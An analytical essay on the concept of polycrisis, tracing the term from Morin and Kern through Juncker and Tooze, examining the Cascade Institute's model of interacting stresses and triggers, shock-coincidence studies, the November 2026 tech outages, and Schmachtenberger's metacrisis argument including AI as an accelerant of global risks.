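# Polycrisis: entangled crises and the case against ranking causes one by one

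## What polycrisis means and who has used the word

A polycrisis is a set of crises in several systems, such as the economy, public health and international politics, that cause and worsen one another, so that together they do different and usually greater harm than they would separately. The usual example comes from the early 2020s. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted trade and left governments with heavy debts. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised gas, grain and fertilizer prices, which strained households and government budgets that the pandemic had already weakened. An earthquake and an unrelated bank failure in the same month would not be a polycrisis, because neither affects the other. When crises do affect one another, a government that treats one alone may misjudge it or make another worse.

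A crisis, in this sense, is a sudden event or series of events that seriously harms many people in a short time. The word comes from Greek medicine, where it meant the turning point of a fever, when the patient could either recover or die, as the economic historian Adam Tooze explains in *Polycrisis revisited*. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide, and writers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Both are major concerns in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Effective altruists usually practise cause-by-cause prioritization, which means they assess problems such as malaria or engineered pandemics separately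 and direct resources to those where additional resources would do the most good. People who write about polycrisis doubt that these problems are separate, and some also speak of a metacrisis, by which they mean that the main global risks share underlying causes.

### Morin and Kern

The French thinker Edgar Morin, who died in May 2026 at the age of 104, introduced the word with Anne Brigitte Kern in their book *Terre-Patrie*. Accounts of the date conflict. The World Economic Forum dates the word to the 1970s in *This is why 'polycrisis' is a useful way of looking*. Morin himself gave 1999, the year of the English translation, *Homeland Earth*, in an article with Claudio Pedretti, *Polycrisis merits renewed ethos* (2025). But the term already appears in the French book of 1993. Patel (2026), in *Polycrisis*, cites "La Polycrise" as one of its subheadings, and the Spanish version of the third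 chapter, Morin and Kern's *La agonía planetaria* (1993), has the matching heading "La policrisis". Translation may explain some of the confusion. According to Mesnil-Duprat (2026), in *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, the English edition turned the noun into an adjective, "polycrisical", which made it harder for English readers to pick up. The 1970s date has some basis too, since Morin published a general theory of crisis in 1976, long before he had a word for several crises at once.

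Under that heading, Morin and Kern grant that it would be desirable to rank the world's crises and concentrate on the first. They consider the strongest candidate, the uncontrolled growth of science and technology, which in their view drives economic development and caused both the population boom and the ecological threat. But they argue that controlling it now would not undo the failures of development or remove the ecological threat, and that technology and civilization depend on each other. They conclude that no single problem governs the rest. In the English translation, which Patel quotes, the most vital problem is the "complex intersolidarity of problems, antagonisms, crises, uncontrolled processes", where "intersolidarity" means that each depends on the others.

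Morin and Kern's most concrete case is the former Soviet bloc around 1992. Totalitarian rule had fallen, but democracy was still new and weak. People had lost the minimal security of the old economy and had not yet gained much from a new one. Newly sovereign nations were turning on their minorities and neighbours. Morin and Kern argue that economic misery fed nationalism, and that together they made new dictatorships possible.

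This idea rests on Morin's view of complexity. A system that organizes itself, such as a market economy, is never closed. It regulates itself but also depends on law, culture and politics, which in turn depend on it. Morin and Kern complain that economists achieved mathematical precision by leaving this out, and so cannot foresee disturbances that start outside the economy. In *Where the danger lies*, an obituary of Morin, Patel (2026) describes reality as woven, with schools, sciences and governments cutting the threads. Morin and Kern's definition of crisis reflects the same view. In a crisis, uncertainty grows, the negative feedback that used to cancel deviations breaks down, and positive feedback, in which a change strengthens itself, takes over. Both the dangers and the chances of finding a way out increase.

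Morin and Kern illustrate these links but do not measure them. If they are right, solving one problem will not solve the rest, but effort could still do more good in some places than in others. Someone could accept every link they describe and still ask which one would take the least effort to break.

### From Brussels to Davos

*Beyond the Buzzword* notes that the sociologist Mark Swilling later took up the word, but it reached politics through Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission. *The mirage of polycrisis* (Cant, 2025) dates Juncker's use to 2015. The earliest firm record is the transcript of a European Parliament debate on 19 January 2016, *Schlussfolgerungen des Europäischen Rates (17./18. Dezember 2015) (Aussprache)* (2016), in which Juncker speaks of "une Europe en 'polycrise'". The debate was about a summit held in December 2015, which may explain the earlier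 date.

In January Juncker mainly stressed that the crises, among them Greek debt, refugees, terrorism and Britain's place in the Union, had arrived together. By June he was also claiming that they reinforced one another. In *Speech by President Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Meeting*, Juncker (2016) told a Greek business federation in Athens that the challenges "feed each other" and create doubt in people's minds. His remedy was more solidarity between European states, a much smaller change than the new ways of thinking Morin wanted.

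The word became common only after Tooze adopted it. Mesnil-Duprat counts fewer than 100 mentions a year in Google Scholar before 2020 and more than 7,600 in 2025. As the word spread, specialists mostly stopped citing Morin. In Mesnil-Duprat's review of 257 texts, every specialist text from 1993 to 2006 cites Morin, compared with 6% of those from 2022 to 2024.

In *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, a *Financial Times* column of 28 October 2022, Tooze (2022) examined the recent panic in the market for British government bonds, which had brought down the government. He went beyond the textbook explanation, market discipline, to ask why investors were so nervous in the first place. He pointed to the huge bill for energy subsidies and to the Bank of England's plan to unwind the bonds it had bought during the pandemic, thus tracing the financial shock to an energy shock and a health shock.

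Tooze drew a definition from such cases. In a polycrisis, "disparate" shocks act on one another, and their joint effect is "even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts". At Davos the following January, Tooze sorted the shocks into economics, politics, geopolitics and the natural environment, and insisted that these four do not reduce to a common denominator. Tooze thus departs from theories that name one cause. In the 1970s, Tooze argues in the column, a Marxist could blame late capitalism, an ecologist too much growth and a conservative an excess of entitlement, and each could imagine one sweeping cure. After 2008, neither a single cause nor a single cure seemed plausible. Tooze answered the objection that entangled crises are nothing new by pointing to the speed and scale of change since the 1970s.

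A month after Davos, Tooze listed three things the word does, in a passage that *Polycrisis revisited* reprints. It conveys how different the shocks are from one another. It also implies that their coincidence is no accident, because they build up and amplify themselves from within. Finally, its popularity shows that people have lost confidence in their ability to explain recent history or foresee the future.

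The last two are hard to reconcile, because the claim that shocks amplify one another is an explanation, and an observer who has lost faith in explanation is badly placed to make it. Tooze partly accepts this. In *Polycrisis & the critique of capitalocentrism*, he calls polycrisis a "weak theory", deliberately underspecified and useful for reminding scholars how far the present has moved beyond inherited ideas. That may be enough for a historian, but anyone who wants to know which crisis will set off which needs more than that. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has since tried to supply a causal model.

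Tooze still saw room for governments to set priorities rather than tackle everything together. In the World Economic Forum interview, he took as his model the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wanted to take problems with technical solutions, such as unemployment, off the agenda so that a democracy could save its limited political capital for problems that need real agreement. Tooze's own example was renewable energy, on which he said governments should be spending "vastly more money".

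### One cause or many?

Marxist critics object to the word "disparate". Cant finds the weak point in the column's remark that a problem becomes a crisis when it "challenges our ability to cope". Cant asks who "we" are, and answers that only the state fits. In this reading, the concept resembles a spider's web with the state at its centre. An analyst can map every threat to the state without explaining where any of them came from. The resulting programme would therefore be to stabilize society as it is, including capitalism and class rule.

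That is a lot to infer from a few words in a newspaper column. The Davos interview supports part of it, since Tooze looks at events largely from the point of view of people who govern. But he probably doesn't trust in stabilization, because he ends the same column by warning that crisis management rarely addresses the underlying trends, and that the better we cope, the more tension builds.

Palley (2026), in *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, frames the dispute as a choice between "bad apples" and a "bad barrel". Palley counts six crises: economic instability and stagnation; inequality; artificial intelligence and robotics; drift towards what Palley calls proto-fascism; American imperialism and militarism; and ecological catastrophe. In the bad-apples view, which Palley attributes to Tooze, each crisis has its own origin, though one may aggravate another. In the bad-barrel view, capitalism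 produces all six. For example, Palley argues that the owners of capital control innovation and therefore steer AI towards cutting jobs, wages and workers' power.

Both sides accept that the crises interact, but they disagree about whether the crises also have a common origin, and so about whether they can be cured without replacing capitalism. Palley's essay describes a common origin more convincingly than it proves one. Its sketch of the six crises leans, as Palley says, towards the United States and other rich countries, and Palley does not ask how many of the crises a different economic system would have avoided. Morin and Kern's own list of ecological disasters includes Chernobyl and the drying of the Aral Sea, which both happened under Soviet planning. Their argument about technology also applies here, because removing capitalism now might not stop a process even if capitalism started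 it.

A third position combines the two. Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, agrees with the Marxists that much writing on polycrisis lists pressures such as climate change, the energy transition and AI as if they were unrelated, when the pursuit of profit has shaped them all. But Albert does not reduce everything to capitalism, because rivalry between states has causes of its own, China's growth does not come from capitalist interests alone, and racism and patriarchy are older than capitalism. Albert instead calls capitalism the dominant driver, meaning the one with the most influence over the whole. Albert also argues that Marxists explain well why finance, food or energy systems fall into crisis, but say little about how a crisis in one spreads to the next, which a movement that wants to change the system needs to know to understand what it can achieve and what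 trade-offs that would involve.

This seems the most defensible of the three positions, because crises can share a cause and also amplify each other. A common pressure can weaken several systems, and a shock can then pass between them. How much damage comes by each route is an empirical question that the general argument about capitalism does not answer, and specialists have not settled it either. In *More than a buzzword?* (2026), researchers asked fifty experts to sort statements about polycrisis. The experts all agreed that polycrisis crosses sectors and borders, and they rejected the idea that it is just a buzzword. Grouping experts who sorted the statements similarly produced four camps, which differed over what drives polycrisis and how far to trust existing knowledge.

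### Tooze's second thoughts

In September 2025, in the *Financial Times* and in *Polycrisis revisited*, Tooze wrote that the word had become less apt as a description of the general scene. His objection, like the Marxists', concerned causes, but he had a different cause in mind. In its medical sense, "crisis" suggests a blind force attacking a body. The upheavals of 2025 seemed to Tooze to be the deliberate acts of particular people, such as Donald Trump's attempt to subvert the US central bank and Israel's destruction of Gaza. To him, calling the latter a "crisis" instead of genocide or ethnic cleansing was an "obscene euphemism". His *Financial Times* column, which Patel quotes, compares this to a stabbing, which people would call murder, not a crisis. The medical sense also assumes a body that was once healthy and that a doctor might restore. Tooze now suspected that mainly economists,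 Marxist theorists and professional managers see the world that way.

This is a considerable concession from Tooze, who at Davos had praised the word precisely "because it's arm-waving", a way to point at everything happening at once. Two years later he warned that talk of crisis can become "panicky arm-waving" and invite brute-force populist responses when nobody specifies the drivers and their relative weight. Critics on the left had said much the same. Albert quotes one who found the crises in such accounts "seemingly bereft of any identifiable agency".

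Tooze does not concede that there is a single cause. Anyone who says "Trump did it" must then explain the money, connections and following that made it possible, which leads back to social forces. Patel makes the same point against Tooze, arguing that every murder has means, motive and opportunity, and that present conditions supply all three. Tooze still finds "polycrisis" useful for particular places, and lists Haiti, Myanmar and the Horn of Africa among the regions where the newsletter has traced entangled crises.

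The claim that crises amplify one another also still holds, because it applies to deliberate crises as well as accidental ones. The invasion of Ukraine was as deliberate as anything that happened in 2025, and it raised the price of bread in countries that had no part in the war. Knowing whether a crisis was intended helps in deciding who is responsible and whether to respond with deterrence and law or with repairs to a fragile system, but it is little help in predicting how far the damage will spread.

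## How crises trigger and worsen one another: the Cascade Institute's model

Predicting how far the damage from a crisis will spread requires knowing the routes it can take, which researchers at the Cascade Institute have tried to map. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) defines a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become "causally entangled" in ways that "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". As in the general definition, the crises must also do more harm, or a different kind of harm, together than they would apart.

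### Testing the definition

A polycrisis must involve several systems, but whether two crises fall within one system or two depends partly on where the analyst sets the boundaries. A system is a set of connected elements that behaves as a whole, such as the world's food supply. The 2024 guide lists eight global systems. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) lists nine, with climate and ecology as separate entries although both are parts of the Earth system.

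The causal condition is more definite. Something has to carry harm from one system to another, and the institute's researchers name four possible carriers: energy, matter, information (including money and laws) and living organisms such as viruses. Anyone who claims that two crises are entangled should be able to say what passed between them and how.

Emergent harm, meaning harm that arises only because the crises interact, is the hardest part to check. In 2020 East Africa faced both Covid-19 and a plague of desert locusts, Kenya's worst in 70 years. The two had separate origins, but the pandemic delayed deliveries of pesticide and equipment, so the locusts probably ate crops that farmers could otherwise have saved. Those extra losses are the emergent harm, and measuring them would require an estimate of what the locusts would have eaten without the pandemic. The institute's researchers also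 don't specify how much harm is needed to meet the word "significantly", so that remains a matter of judgement.

The closest existing concept is systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just one of its parts. The guide lists three differences. Systemic risk concerns harm that might happen, while a polycrisis is already doing harm. Research on systemic risk usually covers one or two systems, while a polycrisis involves several. That research also focuses on the complexity of risks, while the institute focuses on the complexity of the systems that produce them. The main difference is the first, timing, because the third seems to be mostly one of emphasis and people who study systemic risk already accept that a breakdown can spread to other systems.

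Researchers in the field disagree about when a crisis begins. Some define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk that demands urgent decisions, so they count the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 even though it didn't lead to nuclear war. Under the institute's definition, which requires actual harm to many people, it was only a grave risk.

### From stress to crisis

The institute's model starts with a single system. A stress is a slow process, such as rising debt or warming, that weakens what keeps the system stable. A trigger event is a fast process, such as a bankruptcy or an assassination, that combines with stresses to push the system out of its stable range.

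The researchers picture the system as a ball in a basin. The ball never stops moving, but negative feedback keeps rolling it back towards the bottom. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a smaller knock can send the ball over the rim. The resulting crisis lasts until the ball rolls back or settles in another basin. If it returns to a basin that is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

Their example is the financial crisis of 2008–09. The stresses came from investors around the world trading opaque financial products backed by overvalued housing, and from big institutions holding so many of one another's products that losses at one threatened the rest. The trigger event was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, after which one default led to another. Central banks ended the crisis by bailing out large commercial banks, cutting interest rates sharply and pumping money into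 their economies. The world economy then settled into a new stable state of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the pandemic.

A stable state can be worse than a crisis. The researchers point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for so long because they were stable. Someone who looked only for crises would miss some of the worst harms in history.

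The model is most useful for correcting what the institute calls "trigger fixation". During Canada's record wildfire season of 2023, several politicians blamed lightning and careless campers. Both triggers occur every year, and the politicians ignored the warming that had dried out the forests. In the 2025 report, Lawrence and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Covid-19. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans, and the stresses included closer contact with wild animals, fast global transport and poorly equipped health services. Health systems have since returned to roughly their old state, but staff are exhausted and misinformation about vaccines has increased, so in the model's terms the basin is now shallower.

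It is less clear that the model can predict anything. The 2025 report says that if stresses keep worsening, a trigger will "almost inevitably" come along. That claim is hard to refute because it gives no date or threshold, and a long calm can always mean that the stresses have not yet built up enough. The 2024 guide says that no analysis of stresses has predicted precisely when and where a system will tip. The choice of trigger can also be arbitrary. The collapse of Lehman Brothers is one candidate for the trigger of the 2008 financial crisis, but the 2025 report traces the crisis to trouble in the American market for risky mortgages, which began earlier. A fair test would be to measure stresses in advance and see whether heavily stressed systems fail more often than others after shocks of similar size.

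### Six links between systems

A polycrisis needs links between systems, and the institute's researchers distinguish six.

| Link | The institute's example |
|---|---|
| Common stress | An ageing population burdens hospitals and also shrinks the workforce that pays for them. |
| Common trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the sanctions that followed, set off crises in both energy and food. |
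| Stress to stress | Poor families who spend most of their income on food cannot invest in education or a business, so poverty deepens and food becomes harder to afford. |
| Stress to trigger | Warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, which makes it likelier that a virus will jump to humans and start a pandemic. |
| Crisis to another system's stress or trigger | Covid-19 deepened inequality, a stress, and government spending in response to it triggered inflation. |
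| Crisis to crisis | A security crisis diverts money and attention from climate action, while climate damage drives migration and conflict over resources. |

Crises can share a stress or a trigger without affecting one another. In an ageing country, for example, hospitals and public finances could both fail without either failure making the other worse. The harms would then only add up, and a polycrisis by definition involves more than that. The difference matters in practice because relieving a common stress helps every system under strain, whereas a buffer between two systems, such as a grain reserve, only stops harm from spreading between them.

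The links are most dangerous when they form a loop. In the institute's main example, inflation, debt or shortages leave many people aggrieved, and populist leaders use their anger to win power and weaken the rule of law. These leaders promote nationalism, blame foreigners and minorities, and withdraw from international cooperation. Their countries lose some of the benefits of trade, which further weakens their economies. The leaders blame foreigners for this too, which can strengthen their hold on power. The researchers see this positive feedback in Venezuela, Russia, Turkey and Sri Lanka, among other countries.

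Sri Lanka also shows that the circle can break. In July 2022, mass protests over food and fuel shortages drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office. Economic turmoil can strengthen a nationalist government, but it can also discredit one, which the diagram does not show.

The researchers extend the circle further. Less cooperation weakens action on climate change, extreme weather then drives people to migrate, and their arrival feeds nationalism in the countries that receive them. They concede that the chain from extreme weather through mass migration to violent conflict is more speculative than the causes of Covid-19, which are well established. Many of the loops they draw pass through nationalism, so they infer that people's ideological reactions will matter a great deal. That may be right, but the number of loops that pass through nationalism also depends on which links they chose to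 draw.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known maps of links between risks appear in the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*. The Forum bases them on a survey of experts and leaders, so the lines show which risks respondents associate, not which ones cause others. The maps also leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely. Only four of the top ten risks in the 2023 report reappeared in the top ten a year later, which leads Lawrence and colleagues to suspect, in the 2024 guide, that respondents fixate on whatever is in the news. Real events could explain some of that turnover, but slow stresses should not change so much in a year.

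The institute's 2025 report is an attempt to do better by tracking stresses instead of opinions. It describes 14 global stresses, among them warming, financial interconnectedness, political polarization and the spread of artificial intelligence, and explains how each weakens several of the nine systems. It also suggests indicators that analysts could use to follow each stress over time.

This is mainly a list of things to measure. The researchers chose the 14 stresses from a survey of existing risk reports, the same literature they criticize, and they do not test whether rising indicators precede crises. Some indicators also conflict. Income inequality among all the world's people has fallen to its lowest level in a century, but since 1990 it has risen within countries that are home to two-thirds of them. Whether inequality counts as a growing stress depends on which figure an analyst uses.

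The best evidence that shocks increasingly coincide comes from a study summarized in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025). The researchers combined databases covering 175 countries from 1970 to 2019 and sorted shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. They then counted every pair of shocks that hit the same country in the same year. For instance, a country that suffered a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in 1991 would add three pairs to that year's total.

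Shocks coincided increasingly often between 1970 and 2000. The rise was steepest in Asia, where the figure reached nearly 1.75% of the theoretical maximum, in which every country would suffer every type of shock every year. After 2000 the figure levelled off in the Middle East and Africa and fell in every other region. The study contradicts the common assumption that shocks coincide ever more often.

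The earlier rise is not clear evidence of entanglement either. Disaster reporting improved over the period, and the researchers think changes in reporting help explain the trends. Even if rare shocks strike independently, doubling their frequency roughly quadruples the number of coinciding pairs. The researchers warn that coincidence does not imply causation. The Stockholm Resilience Centre nevertheless calls the clustering a "warning signal", which is stronger than the counts justify.

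The study could also miss a real polycrisis. It does not account for how severe the shocks were, leaves out political crises and migration, and stops just before the pandemic. Because it matches shocks within countries, it would not detect a link between a war in Ukraine and hunger in Somalia. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the institute's claim that crises are synchronizing worldwide.

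### The outages of November 2026

A recent run of technology failures shows how hard it is to tell a polycrisis from a cluster. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists several within a week. On 11 November a global outage hit Microsoft's email and workplace software. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines also had an outage. The next day Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported failures.

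The US government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan a bug and Apple an internal update. The only reported link was indirect. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including some at the NSA, did not come back up after the patching.

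In the model's terms, the flood of newly discovered flaws is a stress, and a patch that goes wrong is a trigger event. But the PHP patches cannot explain the whole cluster, because Microsoft began rolling out its faulty fix in the summer, months before the PHP alert in October. Some of the clustering may also come from news coverage, since trouble signing in to a hotel's website gets more attention in a week when planes have stopped flying.

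The outages do not meet the institute's definition. Two of the biggest failures, in Microsoft's software and the aviation network, fall within infrastructure, one of the scheme's nine systems. More importantly, nobody has shown that one failure made another worse. Cancelled flights and late payments were disruptive, but most hardly amount to a crisis in the sense of serious harm to many people.

The outages could still be evidence of a common stress. The 2025 report warns that networks become fragile when they depend on a few large hubs or when all their parts are alike, and each outage spread widely because so many people relied on one provider. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more frightening because they were not attacks. That worry is reasonable. If ordinary maintenance can ground a country's planes or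 silence an intelligence network, a deliberate attack might do much more. A stronger case for polycrisis would need evidence of harm passing between systems, such as a payment failure that kept an airport closed.

### Have crises always overlapped?

Some critics accept that crises interact but deny that this is new. At Davos in January 2023 the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the polycrisis as "just history happening". The columnist Andreas Kluth argued that the situation is not fundamentally new and that people should go back to dealing with crises one at a time.

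The institute's researchers acknowledge that polycrises have happened before, and count at least two in the past half-century. In the 1970s, conflict in the Middle East caused energy shortages that interacted with inflation and stagnation. In 2008–09, the financial crisis coincided with limited oil supplies and strains on food production, and bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest followed. Other researchers go back much further, to the Black Death, which spread along trade routes between China and Europe and struck societies that bad weather and famine had already weakened.

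The institute's researchers reply that the world is more connected than ever before and that people are putting more pressure on the planet. Between 1980 and 2020, air freight grew sixfold, and the share of people using the internet rose from almost nothing to 60%. The value of world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. The planet warmed by about 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010, and the researchers cite a forecast of 0.27°C per decade for the following thirty years.

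The trade figure overstates the change because it isn't adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices more than tripled over the same period. Even so, the world is clearly far more connected than it was in 1980. It is less certain that these connections have made crises more entangled. Container traffic more than tripled after 2000, when the count of coinciding shocks stopped rising. Trade can spread a shortage, but it can also relieve one, for example by bringing in grain after a bad harvest.

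Whether overlapping crises are new matters less than either side suggests. If crises have always overlapped, governments have always had reason to look for the links, so Kluth's advice to treat them separately does not follow. Governments can also learn from how past societies coped. A database of about 150 historical cases includes societies that collapsed and others that adapted. China's Ming and Qing dynasties, for example, kept public granaries that relieved famine after repeated food shocks.

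### Crises that dampen one another

Another objection is that the model focuses mainly on how crises make each other worse. The economist Noah Smith argues that writers on polycrisis overestimate how closely the world's problems are connected, and that the world economy has buffers that soften shocks and help to solve several problems at once. One crisis can also ease another. Covid-19 lockdowns temporarily cut carbon emissions, and some areas near Fukushima invested more in renewable energy after the 2011 nuclear accident.

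The institute's researchers accept that crises can dampen each other. For example, a stock market crash might knock out communications and so slow the panic selling. But their published diagrams contain only positive feedback, and they acknowledge that the next step is to add the dampening links. Without those links, the diagrams can show how a spiral might form but not how likely it is, and they bias analysts toward finding escalation.

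The examples of dampening are not conclusive either. The fall in emissions during lockdown was brief and came with enormous hardship, so it hardly offset the harm of the pandemic. A better argument for optimism is that some measures, which their advocates call "polysolutions", help with several problems at once. A public library can give people somewhere cool to go in a heatwave and help them apply for jobs online. But a measure that helps with one problem can aggravate another. Japan's sea walls reduce tsunami damage, but they can worsen river floods by trapping the water behind them.

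## Metacrisis, global catastrophic risk and the place of AI

A measure that eases several problems at once looks most promising if those problems share an origin. Writers on the metacrisis believe that the main global risks share an origin, and many add that these risks could end civilization. This view combines three claims: that crises interact (a polycrisis), that they have common root causes (a metacrisis), and that they could lead to a global catastrophe.

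Each claim can be true without the other two. On an island that imports some of its food, a drought might ruin the harvest just as a shipwreck blocks the harbour, leaving people hungry. The two crises interact, but they have separate causes and barely affect the rest of the world. In another year, the island's government might cancel safety inspections to save money, and a bridge might then collapse and a hospital boiler explode elsewhere. These accidents share a cause, but neither makes the other worse. An asteroid that killed a tenth of humanity on impact would be a global catastrophe, although no earlier crisis fed into it and nothing in society caused it.

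Definitions of "metacrisis" often merge three claims: that problems are interconnected, that they share underlying causes, and that they threaten humanity's survival. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* uses the word for both interconnected problems and the dynamics behind them. In *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, the blogger NonZeroSumJames adds the third claim and describes existential threats that feed on each other, have common underlying factors and are incompatible with humanity's survival. Someone who accepts evidence for one claim may then accept all three without noticing. For example, the Cascade Institute's maps of links between systems support only the first claim.

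### Generator functions

Daniel Schmachtenberger, the best-known theorist of the metacrisis, has reached most of his audience through long video interviews. In *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short essay on his website Civilization Emerging, he traces all human-made catastrophic risks to two "generator functions", by which he means patterns that keep producing new risks.

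The first is rivalry combined with increasingly powerful technology. Suppose two companies can each test a new product for a year or release it at once. If both test, each earns 3. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival earns 4. If both release at once, customers lose trust and each earns 2. A company earns more by releasing at once whatever its rival does, so both do, and each earns 2 instead of 3. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, a term the blogger Scott Alexander popularized in 2014. Schmachtenberger's own simplified example is the plough. Some peoples might have refused to castrate and whip animals to pull it, but those who used it had more food and larger populations, so the others had to adopt it or lose. He argues that as technology grows more powerful, such contests eventually become fatal.

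That last step may not hold. If each company in the example instead lost 100 when both released at once, a company that expected its rival to rush would do better by testing, because earning 1 is better than losing 100. Greater danger can therefore weaken the trap. Schmachtenberger himself cites mutually assured destruction, which gave nuclear powers a reason not to strike first. The trap remains where rivals disagree about the danger, or where a single reckless party can cause the disaster, so that holding back protects nobody.

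The second generator function is that human-built systems consume the natural systems they depend on. A factory is complicated but cannot repair itself, while a forest or an ocean can, up to a point. Industry takes materials from one place and leaves waste in another. Fertilizer, for instance, runs off fields into the sea and creates dead zones with too little oxygen for most animals. *Reality Check* (2025), a report from the Civilization Research Institute, which Schmachtenberger co-founded, counts more than 500 of these zones, up from 10 in 1960.

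The number of generator functions varies between accounts. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* also lists perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decision making. In May 2023, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger named a single underlying dynamic, the pursuit of narrow goals, and treated economic growth as its by-product. For example, an agency that governments judge by how many people it feeds may promote farming methods that ruin the soil. These accounts could all describe one problem at different depths, but they suggest different remedies.

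Other theorists look for the roots of the metacrisis in people's minds. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, separates "outer" accounts like Schmachtenberger's from "inner" ones, which blame a failure of education, a loss of meaning or the modern belief that humans stand apart from nature. Schmachtenberger accepts that these things matter but doubts that wiser people would be enough, because a company that became more careful could lose its market to one that did not. This disagreement about the root cause is awkward for metacrisis theory because its main advice is to treat that cause.

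### Breakdown, control and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger thinks the generator functions push the world towards one of two attractors, which are states a system tends to settle into. Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* describes them as chaotic breakdown and powerful control. In the first, rivals keep racing until something irreversible happens. In the second, an authority becomes strong enough to stop them, perhaps with AI that tracks and directs the whole economy. That authority would have no rival to check it, and could become corrupt or oppressive.

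The "third attractor" is meant to be a new way of making decisions together, with enough coordination to prevent global disasters and enough checks and balances to prevent tyranny. Schmachtenberger suggests that computing could make it possible, much as printing helped make modern democracy possible. His proposal is more a list of requirements than a design. The choice he presents may also be too stark, because many arrangements are possible between unrestrained rivalry and a world government. States already bind themselves by treaties on particular dangers, and Schmachtenberger accepts that agreements are a way out of a trap. But he sees difficulty in knowing whether the other side is secretly cheating, which is easier to check for some technologies than for others.

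### AI as an accelerant

AI has two places in this scheme. Artificial general intelligence, a system able to pursue almost any goal and perhaps to set its own, is one risk among many, alongside engineered pandemics. AI used by companies, armies and governments is, in his view, "an accelerant to all of them". Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help people design viruses, drones, propaganda and better chips for more AI, and a program that searches for medicines can also search for poisons. Ordinary business uses can do damage too. If AI makes mining more efficient, deposits that were too expensive to exploit become profitable, and total mining may rise.

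The same versatility helps people trying to reduce risks, and Schmachtenberger grants that AI could speed up cancer research or improve batteries. To show that AI makes things worse overall, he would have to show that the harmful uses outpace the protective ones. His reason for expecting this is that developers who focus on the opportunities reach the market first and can spend their revenue on lobbying, while those who study the risks spend time and money and may conclude that they should not build the product. This is plausible, but it does not establish how large the imbalance is.

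Schmachtenberger goes further and argues that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI while companies compete for profit and states for power. He thinks only a group whose goal was the thriving of all life could do so. This seems too strong. An aircraft manufacturer that cares mainly about profit can still build safe planes if regulators ground the unsafe ones. The better argument is that aviation regulators learned from crashes, while some AI failures might leave no chance to learn. On The Great Simplification (2024), Schmachtenberger pointed out that governments restricted leaded petrol only after it had done enormous harm. He said developers should have to prove that a technology is safe when its consequences are very uncertain and irreversible. A government could impose that rule on AI alone, without first ending rivalry between states.

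### Does fixing one risk only buy time?

Schmachtenberger doubts that such measures would achieve much. He argues that preventing an AI disaster would still leave the risks of engineered pandemics and ecological collapse, so dealing with only some of the risks would "only buy a tiny bit of time". Civilization Emerging likewise says that radical investment could slow the risks one at a time, but that they are inevitable while the generator functions remain.

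The conclusion does not follow from shared causes alone. How much removing one risk achieves depends on how large it is. If ten independent risks each have a 2% chance of ending civilization this century, the total chance is about 18%, and removing one risk lowers it only to about 17%. If one risk has a 10% chance and the other nine have 1% each, the total is again about 18%, but removing the largest risk lowers it to about 9%. In both cases, all ten risks could have the same root cause.

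Schmachtenberger's argument also relies on the claim that the generator functions replace the risks people remove. This does happen. When regulators ban one of the "forever chemicals" (PFAS), manufacturers often switch to another. NonZeroSumJames recalls Schmachtenberger's example of a campaign that stops elephant poaching in one region, and the poachers move on to more endangered species. If replacement were always complete, treating single risks would be futile.

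The Civilization Research Institute defends something close to this by reviewing past campaigns. Its report notes that chemical pollution has grown despite sixty years of environmentalism, and fossil fuel use has kept rising despite treaties and renewable energy. It concludes that humanity's standard ways of solving problems tend to create worse ones. But a rising total does not show that a campaign failed, because the total might have risen faster without it. One of the report's charts shows the number of people living with cancer, which also rises when the population grows or ages and when patients survive longer. The starting date also matters. The report compares today's nuclear arsenals with those at the start of the Cold War, when there were hardly any weapons, but the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000 since the mid-1980s.

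Some single problems have also stayed solved. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and lead levels in American children's blood fell by more than 90% after regulators removed lead from petrol and other products. The closest parallel to today's global risks is the depletion of the ozone layer. Competing companies in competing countries made the chemicals responsible, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering even though market competition and international rivalry continued. The solution partly replaced one problem with another, because many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

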